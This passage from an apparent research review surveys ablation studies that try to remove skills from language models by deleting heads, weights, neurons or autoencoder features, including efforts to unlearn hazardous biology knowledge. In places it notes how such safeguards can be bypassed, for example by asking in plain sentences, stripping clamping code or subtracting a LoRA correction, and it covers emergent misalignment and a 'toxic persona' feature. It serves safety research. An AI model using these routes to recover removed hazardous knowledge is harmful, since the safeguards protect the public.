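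They also conclude that skills are more localised in larger models, but their data don't support this very well. The 3B and 8B Llama models do lose more points on GSM8K than the 1B model (about 41 each, against 23), but the 1B model had fewer points to lose. As a share of the original score, the loss falls with model size, from 69% in the 1B model to 62% in the 3B model and 52% in the 8B model. The Qwen models show no clear order on either measure.

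The most complete removals are of coding in the Qwen models, with scores of 0 to 5%. These look most like a way to disable a single skill, but they have the weakest controls. All four general tests ask the model to choose between given answers, whereas MBPP and GSM8K ask it to write a solution. A head that helps a model write anything long and well formed would therefore look like a coding or maths head. For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, there is good evidence against this explanation. Removing the heads found with GSM8K also cuts accuracy on bare sums by 60 points, and that test compares the probabilities of answers instead of asking for a written solution. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, removing the GSM8K heads lowers accuracy on bare sums only from 51.7% to 49.7%. The Qwen results don't include bare sums. The general average also hides some damage. Without its coding heads, Qwen-2.5-7B falls from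 80.4% to 71.3% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts.

Bair and colleagues found the most concentrated effect in swearing. When they removed one head from Llama-3.1-8B, the model produced 82% fewer swear words in reply to twelve prompts that ask for them. But a word count can't show whether the model lost the vocabulary or became more polite, so this head may well control a behaviour rather than carry a capability.

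### Universal heads and answer formats

The search sometimes also returned universal heads, which matter to many skills at once. Bair and colleagues took these off the lists before measuring selectivity. They found universal heads in the first two layers of all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models.

Removing one universal head from Llama-3.1-8B, in its second layer, takes GSM8K from 78.5% to 1.2%, both coding tests to zero, and MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 68% to 23%. The damaged model answers every MBPP problem with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime. Its rhyming and swearing are almost unaffected, so it hasn't collapsed completely. Someone who measured only maths would think this was by far the best maths hook in the model, since it does nearly twice the damage of the five maths heads combined. Its effect on the other tests gives it away. (Three of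 Qwen-2.5-7B's five maths heads are also in the first layer. They passed the filter, but the location is a reason to test that model on more than four multiple-choice sets.)

A subtler mistake is possible with tests of dangerous knowledge. WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.2-3B, a single head in the first layer seems to carry all of it:

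| Test | Intact | One head removed |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.5% | 23.4% |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.1% | 24.8% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 40.7% | 25.6% |
| MMLU | 60.4% | 23.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| GSM8K | 65.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing scores 25% on WMDP and MMLU. The MMLU row shows that the damage isn't limited to hazardous knowledge, since the model has also stopped answering questions about history and law. Bair and colleagues therefore interpret this as a head for the multiple-choice format. ARC-Challenge also consists of multiple-choice science questions, but its score doesn't fall, probably because standard evaluation software scores ARC by the probability of each answer's text, and MMLU and WMDP by the probability of the letters A to D. The head may do little more than connect an answer to its letter, in which case the hazardous knowledge is still in the model and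 a user could get it by asking in plain sentences. Llama-3.2-1B has a similar head.

They found no such head in Llama-3.1-8B, and no heads whose removal greatly reduced hazardous knowledge either. Removing the five best candidates lowered the WMDP biology score from 72.5% to 72.0%, chemistry from 53.2% to 50.0% and cybersecurity from 45.9% to 43.3%. Of the capabilities tested, hazardous knowledge is the closest to one that anyone would want to remove for safety reasons, and the method fails on it. One explanation is that WMDP mostly tests facts. A head moves information between positions, so a procedure such as combining two numbers can depend on it even if it holds few facts.

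### Weights for maths

It's also possible to search for single weights, which are much smaller units than heads. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, score each weight by its size times the strength of the input that it multiplies:

S = |weight| × ‖input‖.

They add up the scores over 500 maths problems, do the same for 500 questions from a reading or general-knowledge test, and take the top K% of weights in each list. The maths-specific weights are those that appear only in the maths list. Excluding the shared weights matters because in Llama-3.2-1B, with K set to 15, well over four fifths of the top maths weights are also top weights for the other test, and deleting the whole maths list destroys both abilities.

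The subtraction leaves 1.5% to 1.8% of the model, or roughly 20 million weights. Deleting them removes almost all of the model's ability on GSM8K, more than Bair and colleagues removed from the same model by deleting five heads. Reading and general knowledge fall about as much as they do when the same number of random weights is deleted. The result held in all five models tested, which have between 1 and 8 billion weights, and on maths tests that weren't used to select the weights.

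These weights are spread fairly evenly over all the layers, so targeting them requires a list of 20 million entries rather than a single location. The list is stable, since two lists made from different random samples of 100 or more questions overlap by about 95%. Multiplying the weights by 1.1 (1.01 in the largest model) instead of deleting them raised GSM8K scores by 4% to 17% in most of the models. An increase is harder than a decrease to explain as general damage, so this is some of the better evidence that the weights have something to do with maths.

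A lower GSM8K score could still reflect a loss of step-by-step reasoning rather than maths skill, because the benchmark requires a written solution. In the example that Christ and colleagues print, the model without its maths weights becomes incoherent when it tries to reason through a problem, while its answers to the other questions remain readable. Testing step-by-step reasoning that doesn't involve numbers would help to separate the two.

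### Neurons for a language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, had earlier used a related idea to find neurons that respond to only one or two human languages. For each neuron they measured how often it is active on text in each language, rescaled these frequencies p so that they sum to 1, and computed the entropy,

−Σ p log p,

which is low when one language accounts for most of the activity. For example, a neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and on 1% of tokens in each of six other languages has an entropy of 0.47. Equal activity in all seven would give the maximum, 1.95. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, about 23,000 in LLaMA-2 70B, leaving out any that were rarely active.

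They then set one language's neurons to zero and asked the model open-ended questions in several languages. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10:

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
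| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Switching off a language's own neurons lowers the model's performance in that language the most, but switching off a related language's neurons lowers it too. Performance in French drops almost as much when the Spanish neurons are switched off as when the French ones are. Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their neurons, perhaps because the two languages have characters in common.

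Asked in simplified Chinese to describe standing on the summit of Everest, the model without its Chinese neurons replied in a mixture of traditional characters and English, but it still wrote about being a climber on the summit and feeling excited. This suggests that it could still process the question and produce a relevant answer, but could no longer keep to simplified Chinese. The location of the neurons fits this. The second layer has about 7,000 of them and each of the last four has over 1,000, while each layer from the 5th to the 47th has only about 100. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers translate the input into a shared representation and the last ones translate it back. If that's right, removing a language's neurons mainly cuts off the input and output for that language and leaves the knowledge in the middle layers intact.

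### Grammar and reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026), a much larger study, compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The tasks covered language (mostly grammar), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people.

Each task consists of pairs of inputs that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every MLP neuron they computed

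(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient,

where the gradient is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes with that neuron's activation. The product estimates what would happen if they swapped in the neuron's value from the alternative input. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which is about 2,300 in a model with 70 billion weights. Then they made the swap for real, using one task's neurons while testing the model on a different task.

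| Neurons from | Accuracy lost on other tasks of the same kind | Accuracy lost on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Models that lost their language neurons made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as well as before, while those that lost their physical-reasoning neurons drew wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This is an unusually demanding test of selectivity, because it identifies neurons on one task and measures the damage on another. Replacing a neuron's value with its value on the alternative input removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer, but Han and colleagues report similar results when they use zeros or means instead.

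The removal is far from complete. The models began with average accuracies of 81% to 85%, so after the most damaging kind of ablation they still got about half of the formal-reasoning questions right. The groups are also broad. Arithmetic and code share many more neurons with each other than either does with physical reasoning, which makes it harder to remove coding and keep maths. Bair and colleagues' detailed results don't show whether removing heads separates the two skills any better, because they include no coding scores for models without their maths heads.

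Tasks of the same kind also tend to use the same words, which could make them appear to share machinery. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested this by varying the words and the required ability separately. They traced the most important connections between heads and MLP blocks in five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion weights. Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and calculating "two times one plus three" used similar connections. Converting the first expression into the second without calculating it used different connections, although the input contained the same digits. So the connections a model uses depend more on the task than on the wording. The connections for arithmetic also contributed little to grammar tasks, even when the sentences were nested like the sums.

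### Editing the whole model instead

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, argue that looking for parts is a mistake, because one part serves many capabilities and one capability uses many parts. They instead edit whole weight matrices with LoRA. Each original matrix W stays frozen, and they add a trained correction to it:

W + (α/r)BA,

where A and B are thin matrices that let the correction act along only r = 2 directions, and α sets its strength. Training shrinks the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers on the target task, and penalises any effect on ordinary text.

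In Llama-3.2-1B, SCALPEL lowered accuracy by between 20 and 43 points on five tasks, including translation and moral reasoning, while perplexity stayed close to its original 11.1. Fu and colleagues also used eight standard methods to identify important components, then added noise to those components. This was generally less effective and sometimes severely damaged the model. On the task of working out who received an object, the best of the eight methods lowered accuracy by 38 points but raised perplexity to 104. Across six models, SCALPEL lowered accuracy on common-sense reasoning by between 10 points, in Qwen3-4B, and 38 points, in Ministral-8B.

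These effects are weaker than those of the best head removals, and the numbers are quite uncertain. Each task has 200 to 400 examples, with 10% used for testing, so a 20-point drop is a change in only four to eight answers. A bigger concern is that the training objective rewards the model for favoring neither of two answers, which it can do without losing the knowledge that distinguishes them. W is also unchanged, so anyone who obtains the correction can subtract it and recover the original model exactly.

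The comparison shows that an edit can be selective without deleting a small part. But it's weak evidence that such parts don't exist, because the eight competing methods were given noise rather than clean removal, and the five tasks don't include arithmetic or coding, for which others found important heads.

### Removals that improve a score

Removing a head sometimes makes a model better at a task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for such heads in three models with about 3 billion weights each. They removed each head one at a time, picked the ten whose removal helped most, and tested all 175 combinations of up to three of these. They chose the best combination using one set of questions and measured the gain on another, so the gains aren't just the result of picking a combination that happened to do well on the first set.

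| Model | Arithmetic | Code (MBPP) | Reading (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 70.4 → 83.5 | 50.4 → 52.0 | 82.6 → 84.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.0 → 74.3 | 47.8 → 53.0 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.5 → 90.9 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 80.2 → 82.4 |

Most of the gains are small, but SmolLM3 makes 44% fewer errors in arithmetic after losing at most three heads.

Why would training leave a model with heads that make it worse? Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they prove for a very simplified attention model. Suppose that two equally common tasks share an input U. Task A should ignore U, so its ideal coefficient is 0, while task B needs a coefficient of a. A model that has to use the same coefficient w for both minimises

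w² + (a − w)²,

and the best compromise is w = a/2, which leaves an error of a²/4 on each task. They show that training can put this coefficient into a single head. Removing the head sets w to 0, so the error on A disappears and the error on B rises from a²/4 to a². The model was already as good as it could be at both tasks together, and the removal simply favours one of them.

Whether this happens in SmolLM3 is an open question. If tasks compete inside a model, removing a head to suppress one capability may strengthen another, and a search for hooks could easily miss that increase if researchers only check that the other scores haven't fallen.

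### From a lesion to a function

Even a perfectly selective ablation can give the wrong idea of what a part does. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* using a system that engineers understand completely, the processor of an early games console. They removed each of the 3,510 transistors in turn from a simulation of the chip and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

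Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, by the usual logic of ablation, that these include "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors are parts of general circuits, such as those that add two binary numbers. Removing one can stop a single game because, of the three, only that game needs a particular operation when it starts. A fourth game might need it too, so the finding probably wouldn't carry over to untested games.

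Someone who only wants to stop Donkey Kong doesn't need to know what the transistor is for, but knowing matters a great deal for predicting what else will break and whether a different version of the game would still run. The best protection against wrong predictions is to test many tasks that share the skill but differ in everything else, as Han and colleagues did, and ideally to find out what the part computes.

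The two main maths heads of Llama-3.1-8B may fetch the two numbers in a sum, even though GSM8K scores make them look like heads for mathematics in general. If so, removing them might also harm other tasks that combine two numbers, such as working out someone's age from two dates or following a loop counter in a program, and might not affect a geometric proof that has no numbers in it. The four general tests contain few questions of either kind, so a one-point loss on them is weak evidence of how far the damage extends.

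## Removing learned features

Heads and neurons are units that a network's designers built in, and each may serve more than one skill. A sparse autoencoder learns a different set of units, called features, from the network's activations. Each feature is meant to represent a single concept.

So far, there isn't good evidence that removing features disables a capability more cleanly than removing heads or neurons. Some tasks depend on a handful of features, but the choice of autoencoder strongly affects which features a researcher finds and how much damage removing them does.

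### How to subtract a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network, which researchers train while keeping the model itself fixed. It takes the activity x at one position in one layer, converts it into a longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero, and rebuilds x from that list. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the plainest version:

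z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In Sharma's image classifier, x has 768 numbers and z has 8,192. Training adjusts the two matrices W and the two offsets b to minimise

(mean squared difference between x̂ and x) + λ × (mean size of the entries of z).

The squared difference penalises inaccurate reconstruction, while the λ term pushes entries of z towards zero. A common alternative, TopK, drops the λ term and keeps only the k largest entries of z, with k = 64, for example.

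Each column of W_dec is the direction dᵢ of one feature, and zᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. To remove a set S of features, researchers subtract what those features contribute,

x′ = x − Σ zᵢdᵢ (summed over the features in S),

and run the model's later layers on x′. As an invented example, suppose x has only two numbers. Feature 1 has direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and feature 2 has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5, so x is (2, 0) + (3, 4) = (5, 4). Removing feature 2 leaves (2, 0).

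Subtracting a feature, unlike deleting a weight, changes nothing when the feature is inactive, because its activation zᵢ is then zero. But the subtraction removes only what the autoencoder has captured, so any part of a skill that lies in the difference between x and its reconstruction x̂ stays in the model.

### Small sets that a task depends on

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed features that help Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from the prompt. They used four tasks:

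- Copying: the model finds an earlier run of random words and repeats the word that followed it.
- Labelling: the model works out from examples which trigger words go with which label.
- Rules: given examples such as "Every storpist is a stopin", the model completes the same rule for a new case.
- Translation: the model sees a few translated words and translates another.

For each task, they selected the features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts and removed them together at the last position of the prompt. They tested three types of autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features: plain ReLU, TopK, and Matryoshka, which also trains smaller groups of features to rebuild the activity by themselves. They only used prompts that the intact model answered correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%. For each control, they removed the same number of other features with similar activity, and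 the control scores are averages over 20 such removals.

| Task | ReLU: chosen / control | TopK: chosen / control | Matryoshka: chosen / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% / 98.3% (5 features) | 65.1% / 95.7% (5) | 64.3% / 95.8% (4) |
| Labelling | 76.5% / 93.4% (25) | 18.4% / 93.6% (9) | 19.9% / 94.7% (14) |
| Rules | 71.3% / 94.4% (78) | 47.1% / 95.7% (22) | 17.9% / 92.1% (20) |
| Translation | 89.9% / 98.7% (27) | 72.9% / 98.2% (14) | 66.0% / 97.5% (16) |

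Accuracy fell in all 12 cases, and always by more than in the controls. The smallest drop was 4.3 points, compared with 1.7 in the control, and the largest was 82.1. The effect depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. Removing nine TopK features eliminated most of the labelling ability, while removing 25 ReLU features from the same layer of the same model left three quarters of it.

These features are clearly necessary for their tasks, but other tasks may need them too. Hoang and colleagues chose features that were active throughout a task, without requiring them to be inactive elsewhere, and reported accuracy only on the task that each set came from. For TopK, the reported overlap implies that four of the five copying features are also among the nine labelling features, so removing the copying features would probably damage labelling too. None of the features for these tasks were among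 those found for recalling which country a city is in. This suggests some separation between using the prompt and recalling facts, which is much coarser than a separation between individual skills.

The effect of removing a single feature also varies from prompt to prompt. Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time in many contexts and compared how the model's scores for the next token changed. Of the 239 features selected for the four tasks, only three shifted the scores in a consistent direction when removed. This is unsurprising for copying, because the right answer might be "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next. But among the features for recalling countries, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data were consistent. So a developer who tests a removal on one set of prompts can't assume it will have the same effect on others.

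### Choosing features by what they seem to represent

A feature's apparent meaning is a poor guide to what removing it will do. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give the wrong answer, True or False, when judging factual statements. They also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads from the model's activity whether a statement is true. They ranked the features once by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by how strongly the model's preference for True over False depended on it. Only about 12% of the top features were shared between the two rankings.

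Removing 16 features that were high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing the same number of features from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model always gave a valid answer, so general damage doesn't explain the flips. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from True to False, and the model got no more accurate. The features therefore seem to push the model towards answering "True", whether or not that is correct, rather than control whether it lies.

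In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained a probe to recognise 174 kinds of action from autoencoder features. They used one autoencoder whose training favoured features that stayed active from one frame to the next. Zeroing the ten of its 6,144 features with the largest weights in the probe cut the probe's accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while zeroing ten random features did not lower it. With a standard autoencoder, zeroing the top ten lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

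This is weaker evidence for a hook than it sounds. The probe takes the features as its input, and Dokme and Vishwanath didn't retrain it after removing some of them, so the remaining features may contain enough information to replace what was lost. Accuracy was also higher without the top 100 features (16.1%) than without the top 50 (13.4%), probably because some features count for an action and others against it.

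Sharma tested features inside a classifier that sorts photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. He or she picked eight features that seemed to represent recognisable things, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Removing any one of them never changed the predicted family on the 50 examples where that feature was most active. One feature's 50 strongest activations were all on Boeing 737s, mostly around the rear landing gear, but the classifier still recognised all of those aircraft without that feature.

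Blurring the part of the photograph around a feature's strongest activation changed 22% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for a random part of the same photograph. So the classifier does use those regions, but several features probably encode the evidence from them. Removing related features together would help test this, but Sharma didn't try it.

### Clamping features to remove hazardous knowledge

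Clamping sets a feature to a chosen value c instead of zero. The activity becomes

x′ = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ,

which is the same as subtraction when c is 0. For unlearning, researchers usually make c a large negative number, so they push the activity the opposite way as well as removing the feature.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Gemma-2-2B by clamping learned features. They counted how often each feature was active on texts about hazardous biology and on texts about harmless biology, discarded any that were active on more than about one in ten thousand harmless tokens, and kept those most often active on the hazardous texts. In one version, they clamped five of these features to −300. In another, they clamped one other feature to −500 whenever any of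 ten selected features was active. They compared both versions with RMU, the weight-editing method that mostly works by adding junk to the residual stream.

| Method | WMDP biology | Four MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamping five features | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Clamping one feature when any of ten is active | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The strongest clamp removed about 94% of the model's advantage over guessing on hazardous biology and about 11% of its advantage on four other subjects. Bair and colleagues removed far less hazardous knowledge when they removed heads from a larger model. The four other subjects were history, geography, computer science and human ageing, and only the last is close to biology. Side effects are most likely in harmless biology, so the 11% could easily be an underestimate.

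It also isn't clear that the clamp removes knowledge. A value of −500 adds a large false signal, much as RMU does. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the clamped model with prompts designed to force out the answers, it produced gibberish, but as with the collapsed models, this doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The attack also failed against RMU. Since others have broken established unlearning methods with more computing power, Khoriaty and colleagues take that failure as a sign that their attack was too weak.

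Clamping leaves the model's weights unchanged and relies on extra code that runs alongside them. Khoriaty and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can easily leave that code out, so the method only makes sense for a model whose weights stay private.

### Would another autoencoder find the same hook?

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, called a seed, and two runs on the same activity learn different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, asked whether the removals differ too. Li used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and trained five autoencoders in each of three settings. After pairing the features of two autoencoders one to one by direction, Li removed each member of a pair separately. Let δ be the change in the model's output from removing one feature and δ′ the change from removing its partner. The removal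 carries over if

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² ÷ Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25,

which means that the two changes differ by at most half the size of δ.

The removal carried over for 12% of pairs in layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% in layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% in layer 11 of DINOv2 with an autoencoder half the size. It never carried over to an autoencoder with random directions, or when Li shuffled the pairs, so these shares reflect something real about the models. The removal carried over to all four other autoencoders for 8%, 33% and 58% of features, respectively.

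Matching by direction isn't enough, because two features can point the same way and be active in different places. Li shows that, at the layer where the removal happens, the same ratio equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c measures how similar the two directions are, ρ measures how closely the places where the features are active match, and r is one feature's overall strength divided by the other's. If r = 1, c = 0.96 and ρ = 0.7, the ratio is 0.66, well above the limit, even though the directions are nearly identical.

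This may not matter much to a developer who keeps one autoencoder and tests it thoroughly, since removing the feature still has the effects found in the tests. It matters more to an outside auditor who trains a separate autoencoder and expects to find the same feature, and to anyone who wants to claim that the feature is a part of the model. Li's results come from image models, so the shares could be different in language models.

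#### When the most important features are artefacts

A separate problem is that massive activations make each run of a TopK autoencoder learn a different combination of features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these huge values put 70% to 99.9% of the variation in a language model's middle layers along a single direction. The autoencoder has to reconstruct that direction, and many combinations of features can do so.

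Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large value is (100, 0) and the autoencoder builds it from two features that contribute (50, 8) and (50, −8). Removing either feature halves the large value and leaves an uncancelled 8 or −8. Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each important feature (the 8 or −8 in this example), leaving the large value intact. In four models, this caused 88% to 100% of the damage caused by removing the features entirely. The damage therefore comes mostly from the false signal that removal creates.

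The obvious way to find a part that a whole capability depends on is to rank features by how much damage their removal does, but the top-ranked features may not reappear in another run. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The problem is also easy to miss in a standard quality score, the share of variation explained. The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of all variation but left 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction unexplained.

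Delisle and Tan largely fixed the ranking by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features with a counterpart in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The problem was absent from the two Gemma-2 models they tested. Hoang, Tiwari, Khoriaty and their colleagues used the same models or close relatives, so this artefact probably doesn't explain their results. Even after the fix, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred in another run.

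### Is clean removal impossible in principle?

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, give a theoretical reason to expect trouble. They want to explain why training a model on one task damages its other abilities, but their argument also applies to cutting weights out. It starts from superposition and runs as follows:

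1. The activity in a layer is a sum of feature directions of length 1, each multiplied by its strength: h = Σ aⱼfⱼ.
2. A model has far more features than the activity has dimensions.
3. In m dimensions, at most m directions can all be at right angles to each other. Some features must therefore overlap, which means that fᵢ·fⱼ isn't zero.
4. Any part that reads feature i also picks up the features that overlap with it, because fᵢ·h = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ(fᵢ·fⱼ), where the sum runs over the other features.
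5. Each row or column of a real weight matrix responds to several features. An arrangement with one row per feature exists only in a larger, imaginary set of weights, which Chen and colleagues assume in order to do the mathematics.

They conclude that no partitioning or pruning of the weights can fully separate the features for one task from the rest. The earlier two-feature example illustrates premise 4. A part that reads along (1, 0) gets 2 + 5 × 0.6 = 5, although feature 1 has a strength of only 2.

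Premise 3 is a mathematical fact, so if premises 1 and 2 hold, separation can't be perfect. But a hook doesn't need perfect separation. If the overlap were 0.01 instead of 0.6, the reading would be 2.05, and the interference would hardly matter. Chen and colleagues say that training on diverse text keeps overlaps small, and rarely active features are seldom active at the same time. Their argument doesn't include an estimate of how much harm a particular deletion would do.

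Premise 5 matters most for deletion. If a weight serves two features, deleting it harms each feature whenever that feature is active, even if the two are rarely active together. In late 2026, researchers were arguing about how often weights serve two features.

#### How mixed are neurons?

The standard example of a mixed neuron, from the early image network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that much of the apparent mixing comes from problems with the network's design, made worse by weak tools. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in networks that have the same size and training data but later design improvements. If that is right, lack of space can't be the main reason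 for the mixing.

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic reached a similar view of language models by looking at what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but its output serves one function, which is to add "John".

These findings weaken premise 5, at least if it means that neurons combine unrelated things arbitrarily, but they provide little support for hooks. Removing the same neuron to make the model worse at discussing hacking tools would also risk damaging its knowledge of the Bible. A neuron can have one clear function and still contribute to many capabilities. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts. A list of them would therefore be readable but usually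 long, and recalling other facts would probably require many of the same neurons.

Cammarata's 90% estimate leaves a similar difficulty. It concerns single poles, but zeroing a neuron removes both of its poles, even if they do different things. A more careful edit could remove just one.

Counts of the neurons in use also don't suggest that a capability depends on a few small parts. When Tigges and colleagues measured how few neurons their model needed, they left untouched a block that is active on every token. inneratom-ai found that even the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons for each token. That is far more than a few parts, but it covers everything the model does on a token, not just one skill.

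### Features that control a disposition

Some features affect what a model tends to do more than what it can do. The best-known example comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In it, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, to start behaving maliciously on unrelated topics.

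Researchers compared the activity of autoencoder features before and after retraining to find those that had become more active. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activity made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it in the retrained models made such answers less common.

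A disposition may be easier than a skill to control through one feature, because changing it doesn't require removing the parts of the network used to write code or give advice. A model steered away from the toxic persona can presumably still write insecure code. Steering with such a feature could therefore help keep a model well behaved, but it wouldn't limit what the model could do for someone able to reverse the steering. Trained refusal may also depend on only a few components, which could make it a fragile safeguard.

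## How networks compensate for missing parts

Removing the part that normally does a job doesn't always remove the skill, because another part may be able to do the same job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 80 on arithmetic and that two of its parts, P and Q, can each supply the answers alone:

| Parts removed | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| P | 80 |
| Q | 80 |
| P and Q | 2 |

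When two parts of a network can each perform a skill without the other, testing them one at a time will suggest that neither matters, even though removing both would disable the skill. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example of two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. An explanation that includes only one circuit correctly predicts how the intact model behaves, but wrongly predicts that the model will fail without that circuit.

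Removing parts in pairs can reveal compensation that single removals miss. The 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs, which would take six days to test at one second each. Testing all 178 million groups of three would take more than five years, and the group that matters may be larger still, like the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. The regression that Bair and colleagues used takes much less compute, but it assumes that damage from separate removals adds up, an assumption that fails when parts compensate for each other.

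Studying the intact model may not reveal a backup part. Suppose part Q outputs nothing while part P works, and takes over only when P is removed. In the intact model, Q is as inactive as a useless part, and removing either one alone has no effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that any score based on such measurements of single parts can rate a dormant backup and a useless part the same.

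### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-studied backups help GPT-2 small predict who received an object. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured how far the logit for "Mary" (the raw score the model gives that token before converting scores into probabilities) exceeds the logit for "John". Three heads, the name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Disabling all three reduced the gap by only 5%, because other heads had started to copy the name. The eight strongest of these are known as backup name movers. Four of the eight already behaved much like name movers before the removal.

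When Gong and colleagues repeated the removal, the gap fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the gap fell by another 0.57, which confirms that these heads account for part of the compensation.

Their method for finding backups starts by removing a known set of heads S. For every other head u, they then compute

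growth(u) = (effect of removing u when S is already gone) − (effect of removing u from the intact model),

where the effect is the size of the change in the model's output. A head that matters for unrelated reasons has a similar effect both times, so its growth is close to zero, while a backup's growth is large. The cost is only two runs per head, plus two shared runs. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When S was a different set of three heads that did similar damage, this fell to 40%, so the method depends on starting from the right heads.

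This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for a hook, because someone with no reason to suspect P would have to try every head as the starting point, which again means checking half a million pairs. The method also works less well outside this famous example. Across 12 tests covering four mechanisms, growth agreed with the measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

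### Repair is usually partial

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a much larger model, with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, and replaced the output of one layer's attention heads with their output on other prompts. They then compared two quantities:

- the direct effect, which is what those heads themselves add to the logit of the model's top answer
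- the total effect, which is how far that logit actually falls when the heads are disabled.

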